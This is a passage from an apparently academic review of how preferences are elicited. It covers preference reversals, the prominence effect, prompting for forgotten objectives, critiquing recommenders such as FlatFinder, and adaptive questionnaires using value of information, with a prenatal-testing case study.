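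Of 102 people in the main analysis, 70 chose the earlier payment over the later one at least three times out of four. When asked for a figure, 47 of those 70 reversed their preference and put a higher value on the later payment. Li and Loomes then worked out each person's values from choices between the payments and immediate sums, instead of from the stated figures. If pricing were the main cause of the reversals, most of them should have disappeared, but 38 remained, or 29 if differences of £25 or less counted as ties. So people's choices were often circular, at least for delayed payments. An interviewer who asks only "which one?" and never "how much?" may still collect contradictory answers.

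### Scale compatibility

One explanation for why people overprice a long shot is scale compatibility, the idea that an attribute counts for more when it is in the same units as the answer. A price and a prize are both amounts of money, so someone pricing the long shot can start from the 79 chips and adjust downwards for the poor odds, but people tend not to adjust far enough. When they choose between two bets, they have no obvious amount of money to start from, and the chance of winning has more influence.

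The theory predicts fewer reversals when the prize is not money. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky tested this with prizes such as a week's pass to all the local cinemas or dinner for two at a good restaurant. Slovic reports that reversals fell from 41% with money to 24% without it. So matching units probably explain a good part of the effect, but not all of it.

Schkade and Johnson recorded what people looked at on a computer screen while pricing bets and choosing between them. People whose answers reversed spent a larger share of their time looking at the prizes when pricing than when choosing. For people whose answers did not reverse, the difference was small.

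The reversal also occurs without risk. When Tversky and colleagues offered the same two delayed dollar payments, people chose the earlier one 74% of the time but put the higher cash value on the later one 75% of the time.

The same thing could happen with flats. If the student has to value a flat in francs, rent may weigh more heavily in her answer than if she chooses between flats.

### The prominence effect

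Asking people to choose introduces its own bias. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic compared choosing with matching, in which a person fills in a missing value to make two options equally attractive. Their participants considered two road safety programmes, of which Programme X saved more lives but cost more per life saved. When asked to choose, 67% chose X.

Other groups saw the same two programmes with one number missing, and had to fill in the value that would make X and Y equally good. For example, some participants were not shown that X cost $55 million. If one of them wrote $40 million, the researchers counted the answer as a preference for Y, because that person would be unwilling to pay $55 million for X. Only 4% of the answers favoured X.

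Tversky, Sattath and Slovic called this the prominence effect, the tendency for the most important attribute to count for more in choosing than in matching. A person who has to choose can look for a reason she can defend to herself and to others, such as "it saves more lives". To fill in a missing number, she has to work out how much money a life is worth to her, so she has to take the cost into account.

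The effect also appears when people value the environment. In an experiment by Irwin, Slovic, Lichtenstein and McClelland, participants compared cleaner air with a better computer. They tended to choose the cleaner air but put a higher price on the computer, and 41% did both.

This is awkward for decision analysts because their interviews mix both kinds of question. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* (1999) proposes that the important attribute gets more weight when the task is to tell options apart than when it is to make them equal. Its three studies found this effect in two further methods that analysts commonly use. In one, choice-based matching, the interviewer finds the point of indifference through a series of choices, much as in the standard gamble. This can produce different weights from asking for the matching value outright, even though both methods are meant to find the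 same number.

Suppose distance matters most to the student. She might choose o4 over o1 because it is 12 minutes closer, then say that a rent of 550 francs would make o4 just as good as o1. Her second answer implies that o4, at its actual rent of 600 francs, is worse than o1, even though she chose it. If she eventually has to choose a flat, a choice question resembles that decision more closely than a question about rent does, but it doesn't necessarily better predict which flat she will be happier living in.

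### Ranges, and the effect of being asked

As Section 2 described, people adjust their weights too little when an attribute's range changes. This is also a failure of procedure invariance, since the range is part of the question. The size of the error is easier to see when we convert the weights into rent. Suppose the student gives rent 60 points and distance 100, whatever the range.

| Range of rents | Range of distances | Rent she would pay to save one minute |
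|---|---|---|
| 400 francs | 30 minutes | 22 francs |
| 300 francs | 15 minutes | 33 francs |

In the first row, one minute is worth 100/30 points and one franc is worth 60/400 points, so a minute is worth 22 francs. The same points over the narrower ranges give 33 francs a minute. Her tastes have not changed, but the value of a minute in the model has risen by 50%. An interviewer can catch the problem by reading the implied rate back to her and asking whether she would pay it.

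Asking about an attribute can also change its weight. Häubl and Murray found that shoppers gave an attribute more weight in their choices when an online recommendation agent had asked them about it, and the effect lasted. So a program that asks the student about rent and distance, but never about daylight, may fail to learn whether she wants a bright flat and also lead her to care less about brightness when she chooses. Her choice would then seem to confirm that the program asked the right questions. A seller could exploit this by asking only about the features its own products do well on.

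### Objectives that people forget to mention

Letting people say for themselves what matters is an incomplete remedy, because they leave a lot out. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked MBA students to imagine choosing a business school, a decision they had all made in real life. The students first wrote down every objective that was relevant to them. They then saw a master list of 28 objectives, ticked the ones that mattered to them, and marked those that matched something they had already written. Finally, they ranked their ten most important objectives.

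Eighty-four students took part and 62 filled in the forms correctly. On average they ticked 13.6 objectives, of which 6.0 matched their own lists and 7.6 were ones they recognised only when they saw them. Seventy-one percent had left at least one of their top five objectives off their own lists, and 10% had left off the most important one.

The list may have suggested objectives that students did not already have. A student who had never thought about the choice of electives might tick the box because it sounds sensible. On average, four of a student's top ten objectives came only from the list, which is evidence against this being the full explanation. But the students ranked the objectives only minutes later, so the rankings cannot show whether a student already had an objective or adopted it on the spot.

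In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) studied why people overlook their own objectives. They had 94 students list what they wanted from a poster for their room, showed them a longer list, and asked why they had missed so much. Of the 78 who gave a usable explanation, 36% said in effect that they had not thought hard enough, and 49% that they had concentrated on too few aspects.

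The researchers then tested remedies. In the largest experiment, 295 MBA students listed an average of 6.4 objectives for a summer internship. Each then received one of six prompts to add more. Except for those given the plainest prompt, students first read that people typically list less than half of their significant objectives at the first attempt, and that the missing ones are just as important.

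| Prompt | Objectives added, average | Students who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review your list and add any you missed | 0.55 | 20% |
| Explanation, then "add any" | 2.77 | 88% |
| Explanation, then "add at least three" | 3.08 | 87% |
| Explanation, then "add at least six" | 3.90 | 94% |
| Explanation, then "add at least nine" | 4.87 | 87% |
| Explanation, then four categories to consider | 3.56 | 81% |

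Asking people to check their list of objectives led them to add almost none. Most of the gain came from telling them that the list was probably incomplete, and a demanding target added more. Students rated the extra objectives almost as important as the ones they had listed first, with averages of 7.23 and 7.28 out of 9.

Examples did not help. In an experiment on choosing an MBA programme, students who started with four sample objectives, such as the school's reputation and ranking, later recognised an average of 10.8 objectives they had missed, compared with 7.9 for students who started with a blank page. The samples all concerned the school's standing or teaching, which may have kept students' attention there. Starting with category headings such as "personal costs" made the lists longer, but students still missed 7.9 objectives on average.

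Bond and colleagues advise an interviewer to let the client list her objectives alone, then challenge her to roughly double the list, and only then show her categories or a ready-made list. An analyst can also ask why each objective is important, which may uncover others. For the student looking for a flat, "Is there anything else?" is therefore a weak question. "Most people miss about half of what matters to them; can you think of three more things?" should work better, although it takes her more effort to answer. An interviewer who opens with "for example, rent or distance" may get a list mostly about rent and distance.

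### Are preferences discovered or built?

Researchers disagree about what all these results say about preferences, and the disagreement affects what an interviewer should do.

Some economists hold that people have stable preferences but need practice to discover them. Plott, who had failed to make reversals disappear in 1979, later wrote of "discovered" preferences. The best evidence for this view comes from markets. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Cox and Grether (1996) compared decisions inside and outside experimental markets and varied the incentives, repetition and feedback. Slovic writes that their work, together with experiments by Chu and Chu, was "finally able to eradicate" reversals in settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Collins and James (2015) say only that Cox and Grether reduced them. Knez and Smith let people trade bets in a market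 and still observed reversals, so trading alone is not enough to eliminate them.

Even if people stopped giving conflicting answers altogether, the reason would be unclear. People who lose money each time their answers conflict may discover what they wanted all along, or they may just learn to give answers that agree. Ordinary life also rarely provides so much repetition or a penalty for inconsistency. A student may rent only three flats during her degree, and she doesn't lose money each time her stated preferences conflict.

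Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, take the middle position that people build preferences when a type of product is new to them, and that these preferences settle with experience. A first-time parent has no firm view on how heavy a pushchair should be, but forms one after owning a heavy pushchair. To study this process from the beginning, Hoeffler and Ariely used unpleasant noises, which nobody had ever shopped for. Each noise had a loudness, a duration and a number of points that counted towards the listener's pay.

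Eighty-four students went through one of four kinds of training. One group read descriptions of the noises, and a second also heard them. A third chose between pairs in which one option was clearly better, and a fourth chose between pairs that required a real trade-off, such as a louder noise for more points. Everyone then made the same 45 choices. Preferences settled fastest in the group that had faced real trade-offs. Two further studies found that making a choice, and making choices repeatedly, also made preferences more stable.

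An interviewer who accepts this could let the student practise before recording anything. The student might compare four or five pairs of flats where either choice means giving something up, and the interviewer would treat her first answers as provisional. Someone who has rented for years needs less practice. But stable preferences are not necessarily good ones, and a student who practises on an unusual set of flats may settle on weights that suit only those flats.

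Other psychologists argue that people often have good reason to answer differently in different contexts, because the context gives them information. Suppose an employer must set salaries for two programmers. One has written 10 programs in a language the employer doesn't know, and the other has written 70 but has lower grades. People who see both applicants offer more to the one with 70 programs, but when people see only one applicant, the one with better grades gets the higher offer. This apparent reversal makes sense because someone who sees a single applicant can't tell whether 10 programs is few or many, and seeing the other applicant helps them judge.

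Researchers tested that explanation by asking people who had seen one or both applicants to estimate the typical number of programs. They then gave these estimates to new participants, each of whom judged one applicant. The salaries the new participants suggested showed the same reversal, so different beliefs about what was typical were enough to produce it.

This account could help to explain Häubl and Murray's finding, since shoppers may reasonably assume that a program asks about an attribute because it matters. It explains the casino results less well, because players knew the exact odds and payoffs in both parts of the game. Where the account does apply, the interviewer should make sure that the clues are accurate. Before asking the student how she feels about a 17-minute journey, he can tell her what is normal in the city. If he is asking about furniture only because it is on his form,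 he should tell her that too.

Slovic favours the view that people often construct a preference while answering, especially when the choice is complex, important and unfamiliar. They may start from a convenient number, rely on the most prominent attribute, or look for a reason they can defend. The way the question is asked therefore affects which preference they construct. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people who design surveys of environmental values should work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". They recommended the multi-attribute methods of decision analysis because these take people through all the aspects of a decision in a deliberate order.

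Payne, Bettman and Schkade drew a similar conclusion in 1999 and proposed a "building code" for constructing preferences well. According to Bond and colleagues, they warned that people often choose badly because they try to solve the wrong problem, focusing on options or objectives that they would not consider the most critical on reflection. On that advice, an interviewer should help the student work out what she wants from a flat, and what kinds of flat she could have, before asking her for any weights.

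An interviewer who helps someone build preferences also has power over the result. The philosopher Douglas MacLean raised this problem for doctors, who are supposed to inform patients and then leave the decision to them. But if a patient forms a preference in response to how the doctor describes the treatments, the doctor has already taken part in the decision. MacLean offered no simple rule for avoiding domination, but he thought doctors should be aware of their part in the decision and have longer and more interactive conversations with patients than usual.

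## Critiquing systems from 1982: showing examples instead of asking

Interviews and surveys ask people what they want before showing them what is available. Many people find it easier to react to an example. A student who cannot say how many francs a minute of travel is worth to her can look at flat o1 and say that it is too far away, or that she has her own furniture. Researchers call this reaction a critique. The user points out how a better option would differ from the one shown. Viappiani and colleagues think this helps people who are still forming their preferences, because each critique concerns a real option and nobody has to answer a question on which they have no view.

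### Questions that come too early

The student in the first section who wanted an unfurnished place answered "apartment" as a stand-in for what she wanted. Ralph Keeney calls this kind of stand-in a means objective. People adopt one because they believe it goes together with what they want. For example, a shopper who can't search for quality may ask for a manufacturer with a good reputation.

The stand-in does harm when a program treats it as her actual preference. The program cannot detect the mistake from her answer, because a student who truly prefers apartments would answer the same way.

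If the program shows her o1 first, she can object to the furniture directly. This makes her less likely to state a means objective, but she still might. For example, a student who finds a street too noisy may ask for a different neighbourhood if the listing has no entry for noise.

### From database queries to restaurants

Critiquing began as a way to search databases. *RABBIT*, a 1982 paper by Williams and Tou at Xerox, described a program for people who used a database only occasionally. Someone looking for a red car did not know whether the database listed it as red, crimson, rose or mauve, or whether it recorded colour at all. Many of these users also found it hard to write a query that combined several conditions.

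A RABBIT user began with a rough description, such as "computer", and the program showed one matching product. She could pick any detail of that product and require it, prohibit it, ask for alternatives, ask for something more specific, or describe what it should be. If the example came from Xerox, she could list the other manufacturers and tick Apple and Atari as well. Each choice changed her description, and she could ask for a new example at any time.

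The example showed her which words the database used, and its faults reminded her of what she had left out. Williams and Tou encouraged the user to point out what was wrong with an example instead of having the program guess. They also kept the display short. A user who had asked only for a "product" saw its name, manufacturer and cost. Details such as the disk appeared once she had specified a computer. Williams and Tou had not yet tested RABBIT with real users.

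FindMe, which Burke, Hammond and Young described in 1997, brought the idea to consumers with a family of programs for choosing restaurants, apartments, cars and videos. A user could ask for a restaurant similar to one she knew but in another city, or click on a "tweak" such as "cheaper" or "more formal". The program then removed every option that failed the tweak and showed the remaining one most similar to the last. Users could also ask for qualities that the database did not contain, such as "casual", because the designers had worked out in advance which recorded features made a restaurant casual.

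The Automated Travel Assistant, which Linden, Hanks and Lesh described in 1997, helped people plan flights. It showed the three flights that best matched the traveller's stated constraints, and she could respond by adding more constraints. Unlike FindMe, it kept her preferences in an explicit model. It also showed extreme examples, such as the first and last flights of the day, so that she could see what else was possible.

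### Remembering earlier critiques

The seven flats show why a record of preferences matters. Suppose the student wants a low rent, an unfurnished flat and a journey of less than ten minutes, and would accept o4's rent to get the other two. At first she mentions only the rent, so the program shows her o1, the cheapest. Viappiani and colleagues then compare a program that forgets her earlier critiques with one that keeps them.

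| Flat on display | Her critique | Next flat, no memory | Next flat, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Unfurnished | o3 | o3 |
| o3 | Less than ten minutes away | o7 | **o4** |
| o7 | Cheaper | o3 | |

The program without a memory picks the flat most similar to the current one among those that satisfy the latest critique. From o3 it moves to o7 because both are apartments, while o4 is a studio. When she objects to the rent of 800 francs, the most similar cheaper flat is o3 again. She can repeat the last two critiques indefinitely without seeing o4. A measure of similarity that ignored the type of flat would break this loop, but the program could still undo other corrections.

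The program with a memory picks the flat that best fits everything she has said. After her first critique, o3 and o4 tie, and it happens to show o3. After the second, only o4 and o7 meet both wishes, and o4 is 200 francs cheaper, so it shows o4.

Viappiani and colleagues store each critique as a soft constraint, a rule that gives an option a penalty for missing the mark. Someone who wants at least 30 square metres, and could live with slightly less, might have this rule:

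- no penalty at 30 square metres or more
- a penalty that rises steadily from 0 to 1 between 30 and 25 square metres
- a penalty of 1 below 25 square metres.

The program can add up the penalties and show the options with the lowest totals. Attributes that the user never mentions add no penalty, so she does not have to give a weight for each one, as she would in a full interview. Standard penalties will not fit everyone, so the program shows several options and lets her choose. This works best with few preferences, because the chance that her favourite is among the options shown falls quickly as the number of preferences grows.

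Tests with people also suggest that a system saves users effort when it takes their earlier critiques into account. Chen and Pu's *Hybrid Critiquing-based Recommender Systems* reports that users of one such system needed up to 34% fewer rounds.

### Choosing examples that prompt new preferences

A program that shows only the best matches can keep a user from discovering what else she wants. Viappiani and colleagues describe a shopper who asks for a cheap laptop. If every laptop on the screen weighs about three kilograms, she may never think to ask for a lighter one. They therefore divide the display into candidates, which best fit her stated preferences, and suggestions, which are meant to prompt new ones.

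Extreme or very different examples can make poor suggestions. Suppose again that the student has mentioned only rent and is looking at o1. The flat nearest to the university is o6, but it costs 700 francs and is furnished, so she may think that living close by is expensive. The flat that differs most from o1 is o5, an unfurnished apartment further away, at 32 minutes. But o3 is a cheaper unfurnished apartment, and o2 is cheaper at the same distance as o5.

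Viappiani and colleagues instead use what they call the look-ahead principle. The program suggests options that are not the best on her stated preferences but have a good chance of becoming the best if she adds one more. To estimate that chance, it calculates how likely a new preference is to free an option from domination by the options that now beat it:

score = 1 − Π (1 − Pᵢδᵢ)

Here Pᵢ is the probability that she has an unstated preference about attribute i, and δᵢ is the probability that such a preference would put the option ahead of all those that now beat it. The product runs over the attributes she has not mentioned.

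Option o4 is worse than o1 and o2 on rent, but it is 5 minutes from the university, while they are 17 and 32 minutes away. If she has an upper limit on distance, they no longer dominate o4 when that limit falls between 5 and 17 minutes, a span of 12 minutes in a 30-minute range. The calculation halves that share because it treats a preference for living further out as equally likely, so δ for distance is 0.20. Viappiani and colleagues set δ at 0.5 for both type and furnishing, and P at 0.5 throughout. The score for o4 is therefore 1 − 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.75 = 0.494.

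| Flat | Score as a suggestion |
|---|---|
| o4 | 0.494 |
| o3 | 0.451 |
| o2 | 0.125 |
| o6 | 0.025 |
| o5, o7 | 0 |

With three equally likely types of flat, δ for type would be a third instead of a half, but o4 would still come first.

In a simulation with 200 options, suggestions chosen this way drew out more than 90% of the simulated users' preferences. Diverse examples drew out 54%, extreme examples 22% and random ones 5%. However, the simulated users stated preferences exactly as the method assumes, and only a test with people could show whether that assumption was reasonable.

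### The FlatFinder studies

FlatFinder, the housing search tool from the first section, came in two versions. One showed six candidates, and the other showed three candidates and three suggestions. Viappiani and colleagues put both online in the winter of 2004–05 and recorded how 63 active users searched for student housing.

| Average per user | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
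| Preferences at the start | 2.39 | 2.23 |
| Preferences at the end | 3.04 | 3.69 |
| Preferences added | 0.64 | 1.46 |
| Rounds of critiquing | 2.89 | 3.00 |

Users who saw suggestions added more than twice as many preferences in about the same number of rounds. The researchers could not interview them, so the logs do not show whether they found better flats.

The supervised study of 40 students did measure this, and the first section gives the accuracy figures. The researchers also recorded how many preferences the students stated and how much effort they spent.

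| Group and version | Found their favourite | Preferences stated | Rounds | Time (min:s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, first: without suggestions | 45% | 5.30 | 5.60 | 8:09 |
| Group 1, second: with suggestions | 80% | 6.15 | 4.55 | 4:33 |
| Group 2, first: with suggestions | 72% | 5.44 | 4.05 | 7:39 |
| Group 2, second: without suggestions | 67% | 4.50 | 6.25 | 3:33 |

The improvement of "up to 78%" in the paper's abstract is the relative rise from 45% to 80% in the first group, whose members had already searched once when they saw the suggestions. Practice may have contributed to that rise. The lack of improvement in the second group doesn't rule this out, because those students started from a higher level and had less room to improve.

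A fairer comparison uses only the first attempts, where accuracy was 45% without suggestions and 72% with them. This difference is large, but with about 20 students in each group it falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Averaged over both orders, accuracy was about 56% without suggestions and 76% with them. The gain is therefore probably real, and closer to 20 percentage points than to 78%.

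Stating more preferences seems to be part of why accuracy improved. Among students who missed their favourite on the first attempt, 83% of those who stated more preferences on the second attempt found it, compared with 45% of the others. A further test did not establish that the extra preferences accounted for the gain. Viappiani and colleagues suspect that suggestions also helped people state better preferences.

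Students chose flats that cost about 7% more with suggestions than without (an average of 570 francs against 532). The researchers took this as a sign of satisfaction, but it could also mean that the suggestions led people to spend more. On their first attempts, however, students who had suggestions chose cheaper flats (527 francs) than students who did not (587 francs), which supports neither reading.

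### Unit and compound critiques

A unit critique, such as "cheaper", concerns a single attribute, while a compound critique changes several at once. In FindMe's car program, users could click a "sportier" button to request more horsepower and acceleration and allow a higher price. The designers had defined this button in advance, so it stayed on the screen even when no sporty cars were left.

*Dynamic Critiquing* (Reilly, McCarthy and colleagues, 2004) proposed generating new compound critiques in each round. The program compares every remaining option with the one on display and notes how each attribute differs. It then finds combinations of differences that occur often, using a data-mining method originally designed to find products that shoppers buy together.

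With o1 on display, for example, three of the other six flats (o3, o4 and o7) are nearer, unfurnished and more expensive. The program could offer "nearer and unfurnished, but more expensive" as a single button. Clicking it would rule out half of the remaining flats. Even if the student does not click it, she learns from the button that she will have to pay more to live closer.

The program may find a hundred or more combinations and has to choose a few to show. A combination that fits many options is more likely to suit the user, but clicking it eliminates few of them. Reilly and colleagues compared ways of choosing, using simulated users and a catalogue of 120 computers. With unit critiques alone, the simulated users needed 5.89 rounds on average. Adding the five most common combinations lowered the average only to 5.68, while adding the five rarest that passed a minimum frequency lowered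 it to 3.8. The simulated users never made a mistake and read the buttons without effort, and the researchers said the method still needed testing with real people.

Results from people are less clear. Chen and Pu report that sessions could shrink from 29 rounds to 6 when users actively chose compound critiques. If users decided for themselves how often to choose these critiques, some of the difference may be due to what kind of people chose them, or to how well the critiques happened to match what they wanted.

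In *Evaluating Compound Critiquing Recommenders* (2007), Reilly, Zhang and colleagues asked just over 80 people to use two systems, one for laptops and one for digital cameras. One system mined common combinations as described above. The other estimated the user's weights from her critiques, picked the five products with the highest utility, and described how each differed from the product being shown. Participants then took the switching test.

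| Catalogue | Source of the compound critiques | Rounds | Kept their choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 403 laptops | Common combinations | 6.6–7.0 | 64.6% |
| 403 laptops | Estimated utility | 9.2–10.1 | 68.4% |
| 103 cameras | Common combinations | 8.5 | 57.9% |
| 103 cameras | Estimated utility | 4.1 | 82.5% |

The system with shorter sessions was no more accurate for laptops, but for cameras the utility-based system was both faster and more accurate. The number of rounds alone is therefore a poor measure of quality.

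This trial had no group that used only unit critiques, so it cannot show how much compound critiques add. In an earlier trial with 83 people, participants tended to agree that unit critiques were better for finding a laptop. The wording of the buttons also mattered. Laptop sessions with the system based on common combinations averaged 8.9 rounds in the earlier trial, which showed each compound critique as a single line of text. They were about two rounds shorter in the later trial, which listed separately what would improve and what would get worse.

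The systems described so far propose compound critiques for the user to accept or ignore. If she wants a camera with more zoom and a higher resolution, and no button offers both, she has to ask for one at a time. An alternative is to let her build the combination herself by marking each attribute to keep, improve or compromise on. Chen and Pu compared the two approaches in *Evaluating Critiquing-Based Recommender Agents* (2006) and found that people who composed their own critiques made more accurate decisions with less mental effort, and were more confident in them.

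Even so, 36.1% of participants preferred the system that proposed critiques. They found it easy to use and said it made them think about trade-offs. Most reached a decision faster because the proposals matched what they were about to ask for. Chen and Pu then built a hybrid with both features. In their test, people using it chose more accurately and with less effort than people who had only the proposed compound critiques and unit critiques.

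### From flats to AI drafts

These results come from products with known attributes and from catalogues small enough for the switching test. In the supervised FlatFinder study, 36 of the 40 participants were undergraduates. They had no obvious reason to answer strategically, since they were searching a university's listings, not bargaining with a landlord. Viappiani and colleagues recommend critiquing when products are unfamiliar and costs are low or medium. They expect methods such as Keeney and Raiffa's to do better for very important decisions by people who know their preferences well.

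A person also critiques an example when she asks an AI assistant for a letter to her landlord, reads the draft and replies "shorter" or "more polite". As with RABBIT, the draft can remind her of things she forgot to mention, such as her deposit. She can also get caught in a loop like the one between o3 and o7. If she asks for a more polite letter and then a shorter one, an assistant that follows only the latest request may cut the polite phrases it added. Keeping a record of the conversation does not prevent this unless the assistant applies all her earlier corrections to each new draft.

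The comparison is weaker in other ways. FlatFinder could check every flat against "less than ten minutes away", but there is no catalogue of possible letters and no agreed scale of politeness. Jannach and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Conversational Recommender Systems*, note that fixed options are unambiguous but can make users feel constrained. Free text is less constraining but can be ambiguous. A new draft may also change a sentence that she liked and had no reason to mention, whereas flat o4 stays the same each time the program shows it.

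Each round also takes longer, because she has to read a whole letter instead of four facts about a flat. In *Advances and Challenges in Conversational Recommender Systems*, Gao, Lei and colleagues (2021) fault critiquing systems for making a new recommendation after every piece of feedback, even when the system has little confidence in that recommendation. This wastes more of her time when the recommendation is a three-page document, so asking a question before the first draft may help.

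An assistant cannot calculate look-ahead scores for letters without a list of attributes and options, but it can apply the same principle. It might offer two openings, one that politely requests a repair and one that sets a deadline, in case she has a view on tone she has not expressed. The FlatFinder results make this worth trying, though they do not show that it would work for text. A single draft carries the same risk as a screen full of heavy laptops, because she may correct its details without considering a different kind of letter.

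Critiquing also depends on the user being able to reject an example without losing much. She can correct a draft letter, but if the assistant has already sent the letter, her critique comes too late.

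## Adaptive questionnaires from the 1980s: choosing the next question

In a critiquing system the user decides what to talk about, but in a questionnaire the program has to choose the questions. With a fixed list, almost everyone gets some unnecessary ones. A student who has just rejected a flat because it is 17 minutes away doesn't need to be asked about one 32 minutes away. An adaptive questionnaire uses each answer to choose the next question. Market researchers built the first widely used ones, and computer scientists later worked out how to decide which question is worth asking next and when to stop.

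### Adaptive conjoint analysis

Conjoint analysis is a market-research method for measuring how much buyers value each feature of a product. Respondents judge whole products, such as a laptop with a large screen for $900, and the researcher uses statistics to estimate how much weight they give each feature. In the older form, the researcher designs one set of products in advance and shows it to everybody. Someone who would never pay $900 reveals very little by rejecting one $900 laptop after another.

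In the 1980s Sawtooth Software released a program called Adaptive Conjoint Analysis. The respondent first rated the levels of each attribute and said how much the differences between levels mattered, and the program turned these answers into rough weights. It then showed pairs of products, each described by only a few attributes, and asked which one the respondent preferred and by how much. After each answer, it updated the weights and used them to look for a new pair that the respondent would probably find about equally attractive.

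The pairs are balanced so that we learn more from each answer. Any student who wants a low rent and a short journey will prefer flat o1 to o2, so we learn nothing from her answer. But if her ratings suggest a rent weight of about 0.4, o1 and o6 are almost level, and either answer will improve the estimate.

A drawback of balanced pairs is that the questions get harder, and the answers less reliable, as the program's estimates improve. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) point out in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* that people's answers are most error-prone close to their point of indifference.

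### Polyhedral methods

Polyhedral methods, which followed in the early 2000s, track every set of weights that fits the answers so far. With two attributes, the possible weights form a line from 0 to 1. With three they form a triangle, and with more, a many-sided solid, or polyhedron. Each answer cuts off a piece. If the student prefers o1 to o4, her rent weight must be above 4/9, which removes the part of the line below that point.

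In *Fast Polyhedral Adaptive Conjoint Estimation*, Toubia, Simester and colleagues choose each question to shrink the remaining set of weights as quickly as possible, which in practice means cutting across the set where it is longest. They use a point near the set's centre as their estimate of the weights. Before the student answers anything, the best cut is at 0.5. None of the real flats produces this cut, but a market researcher can invent products, and comparing o1 with an imaginary flat at 600 francs and 2 minutes would produce it. Toubia, Hauser and Simester extended the approach to questions in which the respondent picks one product from several.

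Toubia and colleagues compared the adaptive questions with fixed and random ones. In simulations with few questions, the polyhedral method was always the best or tied for best. With many questions, a well-designed fixed questionnaire sometimes did better. In the field test, 330 people answered questions about laptop bags and then chose a real bag worth about $100. The results matched the simulations and favoured the polyhedral questions.

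In simulations of the choice version, adapting the questions helped most when respondents differed a lot from one another and answered accurately. If everyone has similar tastes, one good questionnaire suits them all, and if answers are erratic, the program chooses later questions based on mistakes.

These methods aim to measure the weights accurately, because a company wants to predict the sales of products that do not exist yet. The student only needs to choose a flat. If she prefers o1 to the imaginary flat, her rent weight is above 0.5, and o1 is the best of the three real flats for every weight still possible. The next question in a polyhedral questionnaire would be whether her weight is above or below 0.75, but the answer would not change her choice.

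### The value of information

Chajewska and colleagues argue that measuring utility and choosing an option should be a single process, in which the program asks only about things that could change its recommendation. They start with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the person's utilities might be before she has answered anything. The value of a question is then the expected improvement in the decision:

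VOI(q) = Σ Pr(r | q) · EU*(r) − EU*

Here EU* is the expected utility of the best option given current beliefs, EU*(r) is that value after the user gives answer r, and the sum runs over the possible answers. If the program would recommend the same option whatever the answer, the question has no value.

Suppose the program knows nothing about the student and treats every rent weight w between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The three flats have these utilities:

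o1: 0.5 + 0.5w

o4: 0.9 − 0.4w

o6: 1 − 0.75w

The average weight is 0.5, so o1 has the highest expected utility, at 0.75. The program considers asking "o1 or o4?". If she says o1, which has a 5/9 chance, her weight would lie between 4/9 and 1, with an average of 0.72, and o1 would have an expected utility of 0.861. If she says o4, which has a 4/9 chance, the average weight would be 0.22, and the best recommendation would be o6, at 0.833. Averaged over the two answers by their probabilities, the expected utility is 0.849, so asking the question would raise expected utility by 0.099.

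| Question | Splits w at | Best flat after each answer | Expected utility | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | o1 | 0.750 | |
| o1 or o4? | 0.444 | o1, o6 | 0.849 | 0.099 |
| o1 or o6? | 0.400 | o1, o6 | **0.850** | **0.100** |
| o4 or o6? | 0.286 | o1, o6 | 0.842 | 0.092 |

Recommending o6 is consistent with her answer of "o4", because she was only comparing o4 with o1. About 64% of the weights that fit her answer make o6 better than o4.

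For a student who gives rent and distance equal weight, a value of 0.10 is equivalent to 80 francs off the monthly rent, which is not a small amount.

A program could split w at any point, which gives it infinitely many questions to consider. Chajewska and colleagues prove that the best split always falls where two options tie, so the program needs to check only a limited number of points. In the table, for example, the program will recommend either o1 or o6 after the student answers "o1 or o4?", so it does slightly better to split at 0.4, where those two tie.

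Viappiani and Boutilier found that, under very general conditions, the best set of options to recommend is also the best set to offer in a choice question. If the program can show the student only two flats, o1 and o6 give her the best chance of seeing one she likes. The most valuable question in the table is also "o1 or o6?". This result connects these questionnaires with the critiquing systems of the previous section.

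### The prenatal-testing study

Chajewska and colleagues applied their method to a much harder decision. A pregnant woman can have one of two tests for chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome, or no test, and may then have to decide whether to end the pregnancy. Both tests raise the risk of miscarriage. Chorionic villus sampling raises it more than amniocentesis, but is more accurate and available earlier. In the researchers' model, the best course depended heavily on how a woman felt about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome, but many doctors avoided measuring individual preferences and recommended testing to every woman over 35.

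The model's five attributes, including the type of test, the result for the fetus and the chance of a later pregnancy, combine into 108 outcomes. Chajewska and Koller (2000), in *Utilities as Random Variables*, report that interviewers in this field covered about ten outcomes an hour. At that rate, a full interview would take about eleven hours. Practitioners also told them that inconsistent answers became much more common after the first few questions, as people got tired.

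The adaptive method begins with a prior learned from the recorded utilities of other women. The program then repeats these steps:

1. Find the strategy with the highest expected utility on current beliefs. A strategy covers both decisions, such as "have amniocentesis, and continue the pregnancy whatever the result".
2. Estimate the expected loss from recommending it now. The program draws many possible utility functions from its current beliefs, works out how much worse the strategy is than the best one for each, and takes the average.
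3. If the expected loss is below a chosen threshold, stop and recommend the strategy.
4. Otherwise, ask the question with the highest value of information and update the beliefs.

Each question is a single yes-or-no step of the standard gamble, with one stated chance of the best outcome. After one answer, the program usually moves to a different outcome instead of continuing to the point of indifference, because a rough idea of several utilities can help the decision more than an exact figure for one. Its questions were also fairly easy, since the chance it offered was on average 0.21 away from the woman's point of indifference on a scale from 0 to 1.

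The researchers had 51 utility functions from an earlier study of pregnant women. They divided the functions into five groups, learned the prior from four and tested the method on the fifth, then rotated the groups. They ran the test separately for each maternal age, which is why the results below are given as ranges.

| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, average | 2.3–3.9 | 5.9–9.0 |
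| Questions, fewest and most | 2 and 16 | 3 and 16 |
| Utility lost, average | 0.01–0.04 | 0.001–0.015 |
| Utility lost, worst case | 0.28 | 0.087 |

A few questions therefore gave most of the benefit of a very long interview. The program also usually overestimated how much utility a woman would lose, so it seldom stopped too early.

The program looked up each answer in stored data instead of asking a patient, so the test could not show the effects of fatigue, distress or confusion during questioning. The researchers also treated the stored utilities as the truth, although these came from an interview too. If a woman's recorded answers did not reflect what she wanted, the program would still count as successful if it reproduced them.

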